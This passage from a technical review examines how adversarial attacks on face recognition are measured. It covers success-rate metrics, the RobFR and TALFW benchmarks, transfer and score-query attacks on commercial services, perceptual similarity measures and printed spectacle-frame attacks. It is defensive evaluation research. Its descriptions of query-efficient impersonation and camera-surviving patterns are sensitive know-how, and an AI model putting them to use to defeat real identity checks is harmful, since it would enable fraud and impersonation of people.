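Attack success rate (ASR) over all same-person pairs can be much higher than conditional ASR, which counts only the pairs accepted before the attack. In *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks*, Goswami, Ratha and colleagues (2018) drew thin black lines across half of the photographs in a difficult dataset. At an FMR of 1%, a commercial matcher accepted 40.3% of same-person pairs before the change and 24.3% after it. Its ASR over all pairs is 75.7%, but most of those pairs had already failed before the change, and its conditional ASR is at least about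 40%. Counting all pairs makes this matcher look nearly as fragile as the VGG-Face network, whose acceptance fell from 54.3% to 3.2%, giving an ASR of 96.8% over all pairs and a conditional ASR of at least 94%.

The conditional version has the opposite fault, because it ignores errors on unaltered photographs. If a system accepts only one in ten same-person pairs but still accepts all of those pairs under attack, its conditional ASR for dodging is zero. Testers therefore need to report the FMR and FNMR on unaltered photographs alongside the conditional ASR.

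Counting people instead of pairs can hide even more. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) reports the false non-match rate (FNMR) with and without radio interference, but it also counts an attack on a person as successful if that person's FNMR rises at all. A rise from 2% to 3% therefore counts as much as a rise from 2% to 100%, even though chance alone could cause the smaller rise.

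### The smallest change that works

White-box attacks with a single large perturbation budget often succeed 100% of the time against every network, as they do throughout the main comparisons in *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples* (2025). A tester can instead search for the smallest budget, ε*, that changes the decision on each pair, and report the median.

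The same values give a curve of ASR against budget:

ASR(ε) = share of pairs with ε* ≤ ε

The median is the budget at which this curve reaches 50%, so two networks can have the same median but different curves. Suppose fooling one network takes a change of 1.0 on every pair, while fooling a second takes only 0.2 on 45% of pairs and 1.0 on the rest. Both medians are 1.0, but a budget of 0.2 fools the second network on 45% of pairs and the first on none.

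Very small values of ε* need an extra check because an ordinary image file stores only whole pixel values. Rounding to them adds a root-mean-square change of about 0.29 steps, which might undo an attack that needed a change of only 0.5 steps.

Testers can avoid both the threshold and the budget search by reporting the shift in the score, s′ − s, where s is the score before the attack. In the table of ten pairs, the average shift is +0.26 whichever threshold the operator uses. But an average fall of 0.20 could mean that every pair lost 0.20, or that a quarter of the pairs lost 0.80 and the rest lost nothing. The shift also depends on which photograph the altered image is compared with. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) gives two similarity scores for each altered image, one against the original photograph and one averaged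 over nine other photographs of the same person. The second is closer to deployed use, where the enrolled photograph is rarely the one the attacker altered. If testers publish all the scores before and after an attack, readers can work out the ASR at any threshold.

### What RobFR measured

*RobFR* is still the broadest benchmark of this kind. Yang and colleagues tested fifteen ordinary networks, nine defended ones and two commercial services. Most of their published results are for LFW, with 3,000 same-person pairs for dodging and 3,000 different-person pairs for impersonation. They repeated the tests on single frames from YouTube videos, photographs of faces in profile, and 6,000 pairs from the large MegaFace collection, and reached similar overall conclusions on all four datasets.

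The white-box attacks were a one-step gradient attack, the basic iterative method, a momentum version of it, and the Carlini and Wagner attack. The researchers ran the first three under both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm and the last under ℓ2 only. For black-box tests, they added an attack that covers small squares around the eyes, nose and mouth at each step, so the altered image depends less on the regions that one network uses.

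The more accurate model was only a little more robust. SphereFace made mistakes on 1.8% of ordinary LFW pairs, and CosFace-IR on 0.3%. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, the median smallest change needed for dodging was 0.56 steps per pixel value for SphereFace and 0.85 for CosFace-IR. For impersonation, the medians were 0.50 and 0.55.

Yang and colleagues also concluded that a network's architecture matters more than its loss function, the formula that training minimises. Eight of the networks share one loss function, and five share one architecture, so their results offer a rough check. These are the ranges of the medians under the same attack:

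| Networks compared | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| Eight networks with the same loss function | 0.59–0.85 | 0.39–0.55 |
| Five networks with the same architecture | 0.70–0.85 | 0.49–0.71 |

For dodging, the medians vary more between architectures than between loss functions, as Yang and colleagues say, but for impersonation they vary at least as much between loss functions. Other details of training may matter too. Two of the five networks, AM-IR and CosFace-IR, have the same architecture, and the paper's appendix notes that their loss functions have the same formula. Yet their dodging medians are 0.74 and 0.85, a difference that covers most of the range in that row. With only one trained network for each combination, the benchmark can't separate these effects reliably.

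The defended networks show how much the choice of attack and norm can change a result. Three of the defences alter the image before the network sees it, and the other six networks trained on adversarial examples. The figures are median smallest changes for dodging:

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | One-step, ℓ2 | Carlini and Wagner, ℓ2 | Iterative, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fifteen networks) | 98.2–99.7% | 0.73–1.53 | 0.54–0.85 | 1.06–1.78 |
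| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.46 | 0.75 | 2.77 |
| Fewer levels per pixel value | 99.6% | 1.37 | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.50 | 1.86 | 4.56 |
| Adversarial training (PGD-AT) | 91.3% | 4.14 | 2.06 | 10.34 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 91.0% | 4.37 | 2.38 | 10.59 |

JPEG compression's median under the Carlini and Wagner attack is within the range for undefended networks, even though the defence looks strong against the one-step attack. Adversarial training helps against every attack in the table, but less than the last column suggests. Under the iterative attack, the median for PGD-AT is about seven times that of a typical ordinary network in the ℓ∞ norm, but only about three times in the ℓ2 norm. PGD-AT was trained on ℓ∞ changes of up to 8 steps, so the ℓ∞ test is similar to its training.

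*RobFR* computes attack success rate (ASR) over all pairs, including those the network gets wrong without an attack. This hardly affects the ordinary networks. But the least accurate of the adversarially trained networks gets 15% of the pairs wrong before any attack, so its curve of ASR against perturbation budget starts at 15%.

Yang and colleagues tested the commercial services with adversarial images they had computed on four public networks, again using the thresholds that worked best on LFW. Against Microsoft's service, dodging succeeded 76.7% of the time and impersonation 65.0%, although the service was 98.8% accurate on ordinary LFW pairs. Tencent's service resisted the attacks better, but not well enough for the researchers to consider it reliable for security use.

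### Why impersonation needed the smaller change

Choosing thresholds for the best LFW accuracy leaves each network's FMR unknown. An accuracy of 99.7% on 6,000 pairs means 18 mistakes, so the measured FMR could be anywhere from zero, if none were false matches, to 0.6%, if all were. At SphereFace's 98.2%, there are 108 mistakes and the FMR could be as high as 3.6%. The fifteen networks therefore probably ran at quite different FMRs. A rough guess for ArcFace is 0.1%, because its threshold is equivalent to a cosine similarity of 0.284, and Deb and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.28 gave their ArcFace network that FMR over all LFW pairs.

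These thresholds also help explain why impersonation needed the smaller change in *RobFR*'s white-box tests, although Yang and colleagues call it the harder goal. The Carlini and Wagner attack showed this pattern on all fifteen ordinary networks except FaceNet, and the same pattern appears under every other white-box attack and norm that *RobFR* tested, including the iterative ℓ2 attack.

A simplified example shows how a threshold can cause this. Scores for different people tend to lie close together near zero, while scores for one person vary more because of pose, age and lighting. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, with an average of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.07 for different people, and an average of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for the same person. The most accurate threshold is where the two curves cross, at about 0.233. An average impersonator then has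 to raise the score by about 0.21, while an average dodger has to lower it by about 0.42.

| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Turn needed to dodge | Turn needed to impersonate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.233 (most accurate) | 1 in 850 | 0.3% | 27.1° | 12.3° |
| 0.353 | 1 in a million | 2.4% | 19.9° | 19.5° |
| 0.500 | practically zero | 16% | 10.5° | 28.9° |

Moving from the most accurate threshold to an FMR of one in a million makes the two attacks about equally hard, and a still stricter threshold reverses which one is harder. The angles are only approximate, because real scores have more extreme values than bell-curve scores would, and turning an embedding by the same angle doesn't always take the same amount of change to the pixels.

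In black-box tests, dodging succeeds more often than impersonation. Deb and colleagues trained a network to produce altered faces and tested these on several recognition systems. On two commercial matchers, dodging succeeded 83% and 61% of the time, and impersonation about 20% on both. On ArcFace, dodging succeeded 64.5% of the time and impersonation 24.3%, although the threshold was almost the same as in *RobFR*, where white-box impersonation was the easier attack.

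A likely reason is that dodging can succeed by moving the embedding in almost any direction away from the enrolled person. Impersonation has to move it towards one particular template, and a change that does this on one network may not do it on another. Kilany and Mahfouz repeat the general rule that targeted attacks are harder. For faces, that seems to hold when the attacker lacks access to the network, but with access, which attack is harder depends on the threshold.

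### Do the findings hold for current networks?

Nobody seems to have repeated *RobFR*'s search for the smallest change at a fixed FMR on networks from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent test is in *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026). Its attack, BoundStyle, uses an image generator to change features such as age, pose and lighting, and limits how far the generator's internal description of the face may move. *StyleAT* tested white-box dodging on seven networks at thresholds that gave an FMR of 1%, using 216 same-person pairs from LFW and 156 from the VGG-Face dataset.

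Accuracy hid large differences in how the networks performed under attack. Six of the seven each accepted 99.1% of the unaltered LFW pairs, but their acceptance rates ranged from 39.5% to 52.6% at the attack's strongest setting.

The results only partly agree with *RobFR* about architecture. Three small MobileFace networks trained with different methods accepted between 45.0% and 52.2% of pairs, a narrower range than across architectures. But *RobFR* also recommends choosing a larger network, and here the large ResNet accepted 39.5% of LFW pairs while MobileFace, designed for phones, accepted 50.2%. MobileFace also did slightly better on VGG-Face. The exact ranking is uncertain because there were so few pairs, but the results give no sign that size helps against this attack.

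Adversarial training didn't reduce performance on unaltered faces as it did in *RobFR*, but it also improved robustness less. Shapira and colleagues trained a finished ResNet further on altered faces. Its acceptance of unaltered LFW pairs rose slightly, to 99.5%, and its acceptance at the strongest attack setting rose from 39.5% to 50.7%. We can't compare this gain directly with those in *RobFR*, because Shapira and colleagues' attack changes visible features, while the *RobFR* attacks limit changes to pixels. Shapira and colleagues also didn't test impersonation attacks, so we can't tell whether these are still easier in white-box tests.

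### What people notice

Researchers usually limit the norm of the pixel changes so that people won't notice them, but a norm measures the size of the changes, not their pattern. Suppose every pixel value in a patch of skin changes by exactly 8 steps. The patch gets slightly brighter if all the values go up, and looks grainy if a random half go up and the rest go down, but both changes have the same size under every norm.

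Structural similarity (SSIM) can tell them apart. For two patches with means μ and μ′, variances σ² and σ′² and covariance κ, Deb and colleagues give it as

SSIM = (2μμ′ + c₁)(2κ + c₂) / ((μ² + μ′² + c₁)(σ² + σ′² + c₂))

The constants c₁ and c₂ keep the division stable. The terms with μ compare brightness, and the others compare contrast and pattern. If the original patch has a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 5, the brighter version scores 0.998 and the grainy one about 0.63.

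Measuring image similarity with SSIM can greatly change how attacks compare. In Deb and colleagues' dodging tests on FaceNet, a one-step attack succeeded 99.96% of the time and their own attack 99.67%. But the one-step attack damaged the pictures far more, with an average SSIM of 0.25, compared with 0.95 for theirs.

Norms can also exaggerate a change. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation, which people barely notice but which produces a large norm. Plain SSIM has the same problem, and PASS reduces it by aligning the images first.

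Another common measure, LPIPS, compares the features that an image recognition network computes from two pictures, and lower values mean greater similarity. The values are hard to interpret without a reference point. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), a test on general images, an attack with a budget of 8 steps had an average LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing, and 0.006 for saving the image as a high-quality JPEG. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports LPIPS of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.40 for budgets of 8, 16 and 32 steps, and warns that a low value doesn't prove that people can't see the change.

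Studies with human participants give mixed support to these measures. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS correlated well with how visible different attacks were to people. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that pixel norms, SSIM and plain norms of network features all failed to match the point where people first notice a difference. These results are compatible, since a measure can rank attacks by visibility without predicting exactly when a change becomes noticeable. Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, evaluated fifteen possible replacements for norms and released their human ratings so that others could develop better measures.

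People can judge how visible a change is without a formula, but the question has to be well chosen. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), ten people looked at 40 general images from four attacks, all with a budget of 16 steps. They picked out 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of two others, so the same norm allowed very different levels of visibility. Participants had to choose exactly 20 images, and all 40 were altered, so the percentages rank the attacks but don't show how often people would spot them. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019), people saw an altered and an original image together and chose the more realistic one. They picked the altered image 47.6% of the time for colour changes and 43.3% for texture changes, close to the 50% expected from guessing, although no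 norm limited these changes.

It also matters whether people can still recognise the person in an altered photograph. Shapira and colleagues asked 181 participants whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Participants were right about 85% of the time on unaltered pairs, but on pairs with a BoundStyle image this fell to 64.8% at the weakest setting and 33.2% at the strongest. At the strongest setting, the seven networks still accepted an average of about 46% of LFW pairs and 37% of VGG-Face pairs, so they recognised the altered faces at least as often as people did. Many of the successful dodging attacks may therefore come from pictures that no longer look like the person, which would make them poor evidence of a weakness specific to machines.

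Deb and colleagues describe dodging as successful when people still recognise the person but the system doesn't. Their formula for attack success rate (ASR) depends only on the system's decision, as does the one in *RobFR*. A tester could show people a sample of the images counted as successful to estimate how many still leave the person recognisable.

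## Do attacks computed on one model carry over to a closed system?

Measuring the smallest change that fools a network usually requires access to the network's internals. A company that buys a face recognition service rarely has that access, so it usually has to test the service by sending images and reading the replies.

### Testing without seeing inside

The simplest option is a transfer test. The tester attacks one or more surrogate networks and sends each finished image to the target once.

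If the target returns similarity scores, the tester can use them to guide a search. Estimating a single gradient by changing one pixel value at a time and checking the score would take 37,632 queries for a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, so practical attacks change many values at once or alter only a small area. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used about 10,000 score queries to an ArcFace network to design a forehead patch, and report that it also fooled a FaceNet network they hadn't queried.

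If the target returns only "accept" or "reject", the search for an impersonation can start from an image that the system already accepts, such as the victim's own photograph. The attack makes this image look more and more like the attacker and steps back after each rejection. This takes many queries, because each reply carries at most one bit and small changes far from the threshold all get the same reply. (If callers can set the threshold themselves, seven yes-or-no replies are enough to narrow a score between 0 and 1 to within 0.01.)

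| Test | Access assumed | Queries per altered image | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | surrogate networks, no feedback from the target | one | the target is robust, or the surrogates are too unlike it |
| Returned scores | a score for every query | from about 100 to 10,000 or more | the search ran out of queries, perhaps while the score was still improving |
| Accept or reject | the decision only | typically thousands | a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt |

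If none of 100 altered images works against the closed system, the true success rate is probably below about 3%, but only for that attack on similar photographs. A tester can check whether the attack is effective by running it on an open network with the same query limit. If it fails there too, its failure on the closed system is almost no evidence that the system resists attacks.

### Why some networks share weaknesses

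Let g be the gradient of a surrogate's similarity score for the victim, and h the target's gradient for the same score. Suppose the attacker makes a small change of ℓ2 size ε along g. The target's score then rises by about

ε × ‖h‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between g and h. A direct attack on the target would raise it by ε × ‖h‖, so cos θ is the share of the effect that carries over. The two networks can arrange their embeddings quite differently, as long as they respond to the same pixels in the same way.

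For example, suppose a direct attack would raise a score from 0.05 to 0.65, the threshold is 0.30, and cos θ is 0.30. The transferred image reaches only 0.23 and fails. Averaging the gradients of several surrogates helps, because what they share adds up and their individual quirks partly cancel. If every pair of networks, including the target, has a cosine of c between its gradients, the average of K equally long surrogate gradients has a cosine with the target's of

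c√K / √(1 + (K − 1)c)

With c at 0.30, four surrogates give a cosine of 0.44, and the image reaches 0.31 and passes. Adding more surrogates cannot raise the cosine above √c, which is about 0.55 here.

In *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition*, Zhong and Deng measured how much transfer varies. They attempted all 10,000 impersonations between 100 source photographs and 100 target photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 10 steps. In each of three experiments, they compared four networks that differed mainly in one respect. They set each threshold to allow one false match in 1,000 on LFW. The standard LFW test has only 3,000 different-person pairs, so three pairs determined each threshold.

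| What differs between surrogate and target | Success of the basic attack | Success of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 5.0–66.0% | 64.0–96.8% |
| Loss function | 6.4–61.3% | 82.3–98.3% |
| Architecture | 4.2–52.1% | 64.8–99.7% |

Networks with similar building blocks share more weaknesses. The basic attack carried over 40% to 52% of the time between ResNet-50 and SENet-50, which have the same type of block, but only 12% to 18% of the time from either of them to MobileNet or Inception-ResNet. Tong and colleagues found that knowing the target's architecture usually helped attackers more than knowing its training data, but the ranges in the table overlap too much to confirm this.

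The success rate also depends on the direction of transfer. Basic attacks computed on a network trained on the VGGFace2 dataset fooled one trained on the smaller WebFace dataset 66% of the time, but only 7% of attacks in the other direction succeeded. The angle between two gradients is the same in both directions, so something else must cause the difference. The target's steepness and its distance from the threshold are likely candidates.

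The choice of attack can matter more than any of these differences. The basic attack, computed on the WebFace network, succeeded 5.0% of the time against a network trained on the larger MS1M dataset. Momentum raised this to 14.5%, and randomly shifting, rotating and scaling the image at each step raised it to 50.2%. Zhong and Deng's own addition, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogate so that one network behaves like many, raised it to 64.0%.

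Differences outside the network can also block transfer. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues used the same ArcFace network as surrogate and target but varied the face detector that crops the photograph. Dodging with LowKey, a cloaking tool, always succeeded when the detectors matched, but only 22% of the time with some mismatched detectors. The threshold allowed a 5% false match rate, which is lenient and so makes dodging harder. The method used to shrink the crop had little effect.

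An attacker can prepare for an unknown detector by optimising the image over several detectors and resizing methods at once. In one case with mismatched preprocessing, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90%. A service may use any detector, so a transfer test that assumes one particular crop can make the service look more robust than it is.

### TALFW, a fixed set of altered faces

In 2020, Zhong and Deng turned their attack into a reusable test called TALFW, short for Transferable Adversarial LFW. They altered 4,069 LFW photographs using private surrogate networks, choosing them so that as few images as possible would affect as many of LFW's 6,000 standard pairs as possible. Anyone with the set can run it like an ordinary accuracy test. These are some of the original results:

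| System | Accuracy on LFW | Accuracy on TALFW |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, ResNet-100 | 99.82% | 63.45% |
| ArcFace, MobileNet | 99.35% | 50.77% |
| Amazon | 99.47% | 69.28% |
| Microsoft | 98.12% | 70.93% |
| Baidu | 97.72% | 72.07% |
| Face++ | 96.95% | 73.90% |

Combining the four commercial services gave 72.33%, lower than Face++ alone. Their weaknesses overlapped enough that checking a result with another supplier's service offered little protection.

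Subtracting accuracy on TALFW from 100% doesn't give the attack success rate. The usual LFW protocol chooses a threshold on some of the pairs and measures accuracy on the rest. Zhong and Deng kept it, so they probably refitted the thresholds to altered pairs. Accuracy can then hardly fall below 50%, because a threshold that accepts every pair is right half the time. A deployed service with a fixed threshold could do much worse than the table suggests.

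In a separate test, the researchers sent impersonation images to Face++, which returns its thresholds for three false match rates along with each score. When computed on three surrogate models trained on MS1M, the strongest attack succeeded 88.4% of the time at a false match rate of one in 1,000 and 73.7% at the stricter rate of one in 100,000.

### Transfer results from 2025 and 2026

Many recent attacks generate realistic altered faces instead of adding pixel noise. *DiffAttack* (2026) reports that its attack transfers better than earlier noise and makeup attacks to three open networks, IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace. It sets thresholds at a false match rate of one in 100, which is 10,000 times looser than the default in NIST's 1:1 test. Success at that threshold is little evidence that the attack would work at a bank or a border gate.

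*Adv-TGD* (2026) uses four networks (IR152, IRSE50, MobileFace and FaceNet), computing attacks on three and testing them on the fourth. It also reports how often unaltered photographs already match the target person, which on CelebA-HQ ranges from 0.8% for FaceNet to 13.6% for MobileFace. If an attack scored 50% on that MobileFace test, up to 13.6 percentage points could come from pairs that already matched, and the success rate among the remaining pairs could be as low as about 42%.

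Kim and colleagues (2025) used CelebA-HQ photographs to test whether their attack transfers to Amazon's face comparison service. The attack generates a synthetic face meant to match a chosen person while showing a different attribute, such as another gender. Without using the service's scores, it succeeded between 22.2% and 62.8% of the time at the default threshold of 0.80 and between 1.2% and 6.6% at the stricter threshold of 0.99, depending on the attribute. A recent diffusion-based attack that they adapted for comparison succeeded 29.9% of the time at 0.80 and 3.4% at 0.99.

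### Can a fixed suite replace new attacks?

TALFW measures how a system handles one collection of images. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, had a harder goal. They wanted to use a network's score on a fixed suite, RobFace, to predict how it would do under a full white-box attack, without running the attack.

RobFace covers eight kinds of change, including pixel noise under two norms, glasses, face masks, lighting and pose. For each kind, Zhang and Sun took 6,000 pairs of photographs from three public datasets and attacked one image in each pair, using a single ArcFace-trained network. Whenever a step of the attack fooled this network more than before, they saved the altered image as a candidate, so the candidates ranged from nearly harmless to very effective. For glasses, this produced about 600,000 candidates.

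They then used a computer search to choose a small subset. They ran PGD attacks on five open networks and looked for the images on which those networks' scores best tracked the PGD results. For glasses, they kept 2,334 cases. Running the suite took about 0.3% as long as running PGD. For FaceNet, it took an average of 25 seconds instead of almost three hours.

Across all nine open networks, the correlation between RobFace scores and PGD results ranged from 0.90 for glasses to 0.99 for several other changes. But these figures include the five networks used to choose the images. The average for the remaining networks was 0.95. The paper reports three of these, although removing five from nine leaves four. A correlation must reach 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level with four networks, and exceed 0.99 with three, so the evidence that RobFace works on unfamiliar networks is weak.

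One of Zhang and Sun's checks shows how easily the selection can overfit the tuning networks. When they removed the terms that favour strong images and a wide spread of scores, the correlation for glasses was 1.0 on the tuning networks and −0.83 on the other networks.

Scores on the suite could differ widely from accuracy under PGD even if the two correlated perfectly. If three networks kept 10%, 20% and 30% of their decisions correct under PGD but scored 60%, 70% and 80% on the suite, the correlation would be 1. RobFace shows a similar gap for lighting changes, where the correlation is 0.99. The suite may help a buyer rank several systems, but it doesn't measure how often attacks on them succeed. Zhang and Sun didn't test it on a commercial service, whose detector and image checks might change the ranking.

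### What happens when developers train on the suite

A public test set such as RobFace loses value once developers can train on it. When Zhang and Sun trained one of their nine networks further on RobFace, the network's score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. The score fell to 0.52 on a fresh set of images chosen with a different random seed.

They attribute the remaining gain to real improvement, since training on altered faces is a form of adversarial training. That's plausible, but the new seed changed only which candidates the search picked, not the method or the network that produced them. The retrained network may therefore have learned to handle that particular style of altered glasses. A new PGD attack on the retrained network would have shown how much of the gain was real.

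Weak defences can also score well on a fixed set of adversarial images. Saving images as low-quality JPEGs raised an ArcFace network's accuracy on TALFW from 54.2% to 73.9%, and blurring them raised it to 78.0%. But when Yang and colleagues directly attacked a network that used JPEG compression as a defence, the strongest attack needed no larger a change than on many undefended networks. Compression can disrupt noise that was computed without it, but an attacker who knows about it can adapt.

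Even if nobody trains on TALFW, its images may stop fooling newer networks, as happened with the early master faces. A high TALFW score in 2026 could mean that a network is robust, or only that it differs from the surrogates used in 2020. Testers can still use an old set to compare two versions of one system, but to judge how the system would handle an attack today, they need new, private images made with current surrogates.

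### How much do 100 scores give away?

Operators often rely on query limits to stop score-based attacks. A limit of a few hundred queries per day would badly slow an attack that needs 10,000, and operators can also look for long runs of nearly identical images. But Kim and colleagues show that far fewer queries can be enough.

The attacker has their own face network and a second model that generates faces from embeddings. The attack requires the target service to return scores. For each person to be impersonated, the attacker sends one batch of 100 comparisons. The attacker chooses them all in advance, so there is no gradual search for the operator to notice.

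The figure of 100 excludes a one-off set-up in which the attacker compares the 100 prepared images with one another. The researchers count this as 10,000 scores, and the attacker can reuse the results for every target. Without the set-up, success at the 0.80 threshold fell from 67–94% to 24–72% on LFW and FairFace, a dataset balanced by ethnic group. At the 0.99 threshold, success without it never exceeded 1.5%.

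On the CelebA-HQ photographs, the transfer attack succeeded 22.2% to 62.8% of the time at a threshold of 0.80, and adding the scores raised this to between 92.0% and 99.2%. At a threshold of 0.99, the attack with scores succeeded 8.6% to 41.0% of the time. (The paper's text gives 13.7% as the maximum at 0.99, which is true only of the LFW and FairFace tests.) An image counts as a success only if it matches the target and an automatic classifier also detects the intended attribute. The researchers also tested Tencent's service, whose default threshold is 0.60.

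A failed transfer test can make a vulnerable service look safe. On FairFace, the attack without scores had success rates of only 0.01% and 0% at the 0.80 threshold, while the attack with scores succeeded 91.0% to 93.9% of the time. The transfer result is odd, because the same kind of transfer attack had succeeded on 24% to 48% of LFW images. A problem with image preparation might explain it.

A query limit also has to apply where the attacker sends the queries. The researchers put synthetic faces on dating profiles and passed the apps' live verification with their own faces. Two of the three apps are publicly known to use Amazon's service. The researchers had queried that service directly, so stricter limits inside the apps wouldn't have affected those queries. This was a demonstration on the researchers' own accounts, so it doesn't provide a success rate.

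We can estimate how low a limit would have to be from Kim and colleagues' geometric analysis. For embeddings of d numbers and a cosine threshold τ, the attack needs about dτ² scores per target before the average synthetic face matches. With 512 numbers and a threshold of 0.342, that is about 60 scores. Raising the threshold to 0.50 would increase this to 128, but the system would also reject more genuine users. When the researchers trained a prototype network to work with a higher threshold, the attack's success rate fell by more than 80% with the same number of queries.

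Returning only a decision, or adding noise to the scores, would remove much of the information this attack relies on. Kim and colleagues warn that hiding scores might conflict with European rules on explaining automated decisions. Their experiments can't settle whether those rules require a numerical score, which is a legal question. A query limit that stops gradual searches doesn't by itself make a service safe.

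### Repeating a test on a commercial service

A downloaded network stays the same, but a supplier can change an online service at any time without telling its customers. Yang and colleagues measured 98.8% accuracy for Microsoft's service on ordinary LFW pairs, while Zhong and Deng measured 98.12% on the 6,000 standard pairs in the same year. That is roughly 70 mistakes compared with 110. The difference might come from an update, another regional version of the service or the choice of threshold. Zhong and Deng give no date or version for their tests, so nobody can now determine the cause.

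A useful report gives the dates of the first and last query, the region, the model version if the supplier states one, and the threshold and its scale. Amazon's 0.80, for example, is a confidence score, not a cosine similarity, and a supplier could recalibrate its scores without changing the network. Keeping every raw score lets readers apply another threshold later.

Testers can detect many unannounced updates by sending the same few unaltered image pairs at the start, during and at the end of a test. If identical files get different scores, the service has changed, and results from before and after the change should not be combined. If a service adds noise to its scores, testers need to send each pair several times to measure the normal variation.

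Rate limits make a test take longer, so the system is more likely to be updated before the test ends. At five queries a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes 33 hours for one photograph and 139 days for 100 photographs. Testers may respond by using fewer photographs or stopping each search early, and both choices weaken the result. The report should give the number of queries allowed for each image, because the number an attack can make in a day depends on the rate limit.

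Hidden image checks can make an attack fail before the image reaches the face network. A service may compress the upload, refuse it as low quality or find no face in it. Testers should record refusals and failed face detections separately from low similarity scores. They can also send copies of the original photographs with random noise of the same size as the attack's changes. If the service refuses these copies as often as the attack images, the check is probably reacting to noise in general, and an attack with smoother changes might get past it.

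## Do tests on altered image files predict what happens at a camera?

Most of the attacks described so far were image files sent straight to a network or an online service. At a door or a border gate, an attacker usually has to put something in front of a camera, and the system makes its own file from what the camera captures. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* that the attack pattern has to survive two conversions, from file to object and back to file, and that each loses information.

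### From file to face and back

Suppose Emil has an altered photo of himself in which patterned spectacle frames make the system match him to Marek. To use the pattern at the office door, he has to print it, wear it and let the camera photograph him. Every step before the system computes the embedding can change whether he still matches Marek.

| Step | How it can weaken the attack | New failure it can cause |
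|---|---|---|
| Printing | shifts colours and blurs fine detail | glossy paper reflects a lamp and hides part of the face |
| Pose and distance | turns, bends or shrinks the pattern | a turned or distant face scores lower even without a pattern |
| Lighting | changes colours and contrast | shadow or glare hides part of the face |
| Camera and compression | remove fine detail | blur lowers genuine scores too |
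| Face detection | finds no face, so an impersonation ends there | misses the person, or picks the wrong face |
| Alignment | moves the pattern out of its planned position | an accessory misplaces the landmarks and spoils the crop |
| Quality check | refuses a covered or blurred face | refuses genuine users |
| Liveness check | recognises paper, a screen or a mask | rejects a real face, or accepts an unfamiliar fake |

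Most of these losses make impersonation harder, but they can help with dodging, because anything that degrades the image also tends to lower its score against the person's own template.

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues measured the error from printing in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016). In their white-box tests on files, every dodging and impersonation attempt succeeded with an average change of 1.7 steps to the pixels of the face. When they printed a pattern and scanned it, the average error was 22.9 steps per pixel, about 13 times as large. They concluded that such faint changes would probably not survive in practice, though they didn't print one. The comparison of sizes is weak evidence at best, because networks tolerate a lot of random error. Whether printing destroys the particular pattern that the attack relies on matters more.

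### The spectacle frames of 2016

Sharif and colleagues therefore confined the changes to spectacle frames, which can carry bolder patterns. Three of the researchers wore the printed frames. They made white-box attacks on two classifiers built on VGG Face, one trained to recognise ten people and the other 143. Both groups included the three wearers. The researchers took 30 to 50 photographs per session in a room without outside windows. The wearer stayed at a fixed distance from the camera, kept a neutral expression and moved only slightly.

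On files, frames of this kind had fooled both classifiers in every attempt. The printed frames gave these impersonation results:

| Wearer | People in the classifier | Success if the highest score wins | Success if it must also reach a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 2 | 10 | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 16.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 143 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 143 | 16.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 143 | 100% | 100% |

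Dodging succeeded in 97% to 100% of photographs in five of the six cases. In the sixth, wearer 3 never fooled the ten-person classifier until the researchers gave him larger frames, which raised his success rate to 80%. He was the only person who wore glasses in that classifier's training photographs, so it may have learned to associate glasses with him.

The tests on files predicted dodging fairly well, but they did not predict that two of the impersonations would work only one time in six at the camera. The comparison is rough because the file tests used more people and only three photographs of each.

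These results are also weak evidence about systems that use a gallery of templates. Dodging only required another name to rank first. The thresholds in the last column, 0.85 and 0.90, applied to softmax probabilities, which depend on how well the face matches everyone else. A stranger can get a high probability for Marek because the other nine people match even worse, whereas a cosine threshold applies only to the similarity to Marek's template.

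Nobody wore plain frames for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the dodging came from the pattern. Covering part of the face may sometimes have been enough. When the researchers drew randomly coloured glasses on image files and sent them to the commercial service Face++, several of the images dodged recognition straight away.

According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, later work found that the original eyeglass frames didn't fool newer face networks. The team that made them had meanwhile published *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2019), which describes a method for making sturdier and less conspicuous frames.

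### Printed patches and phone screens against embedding systems

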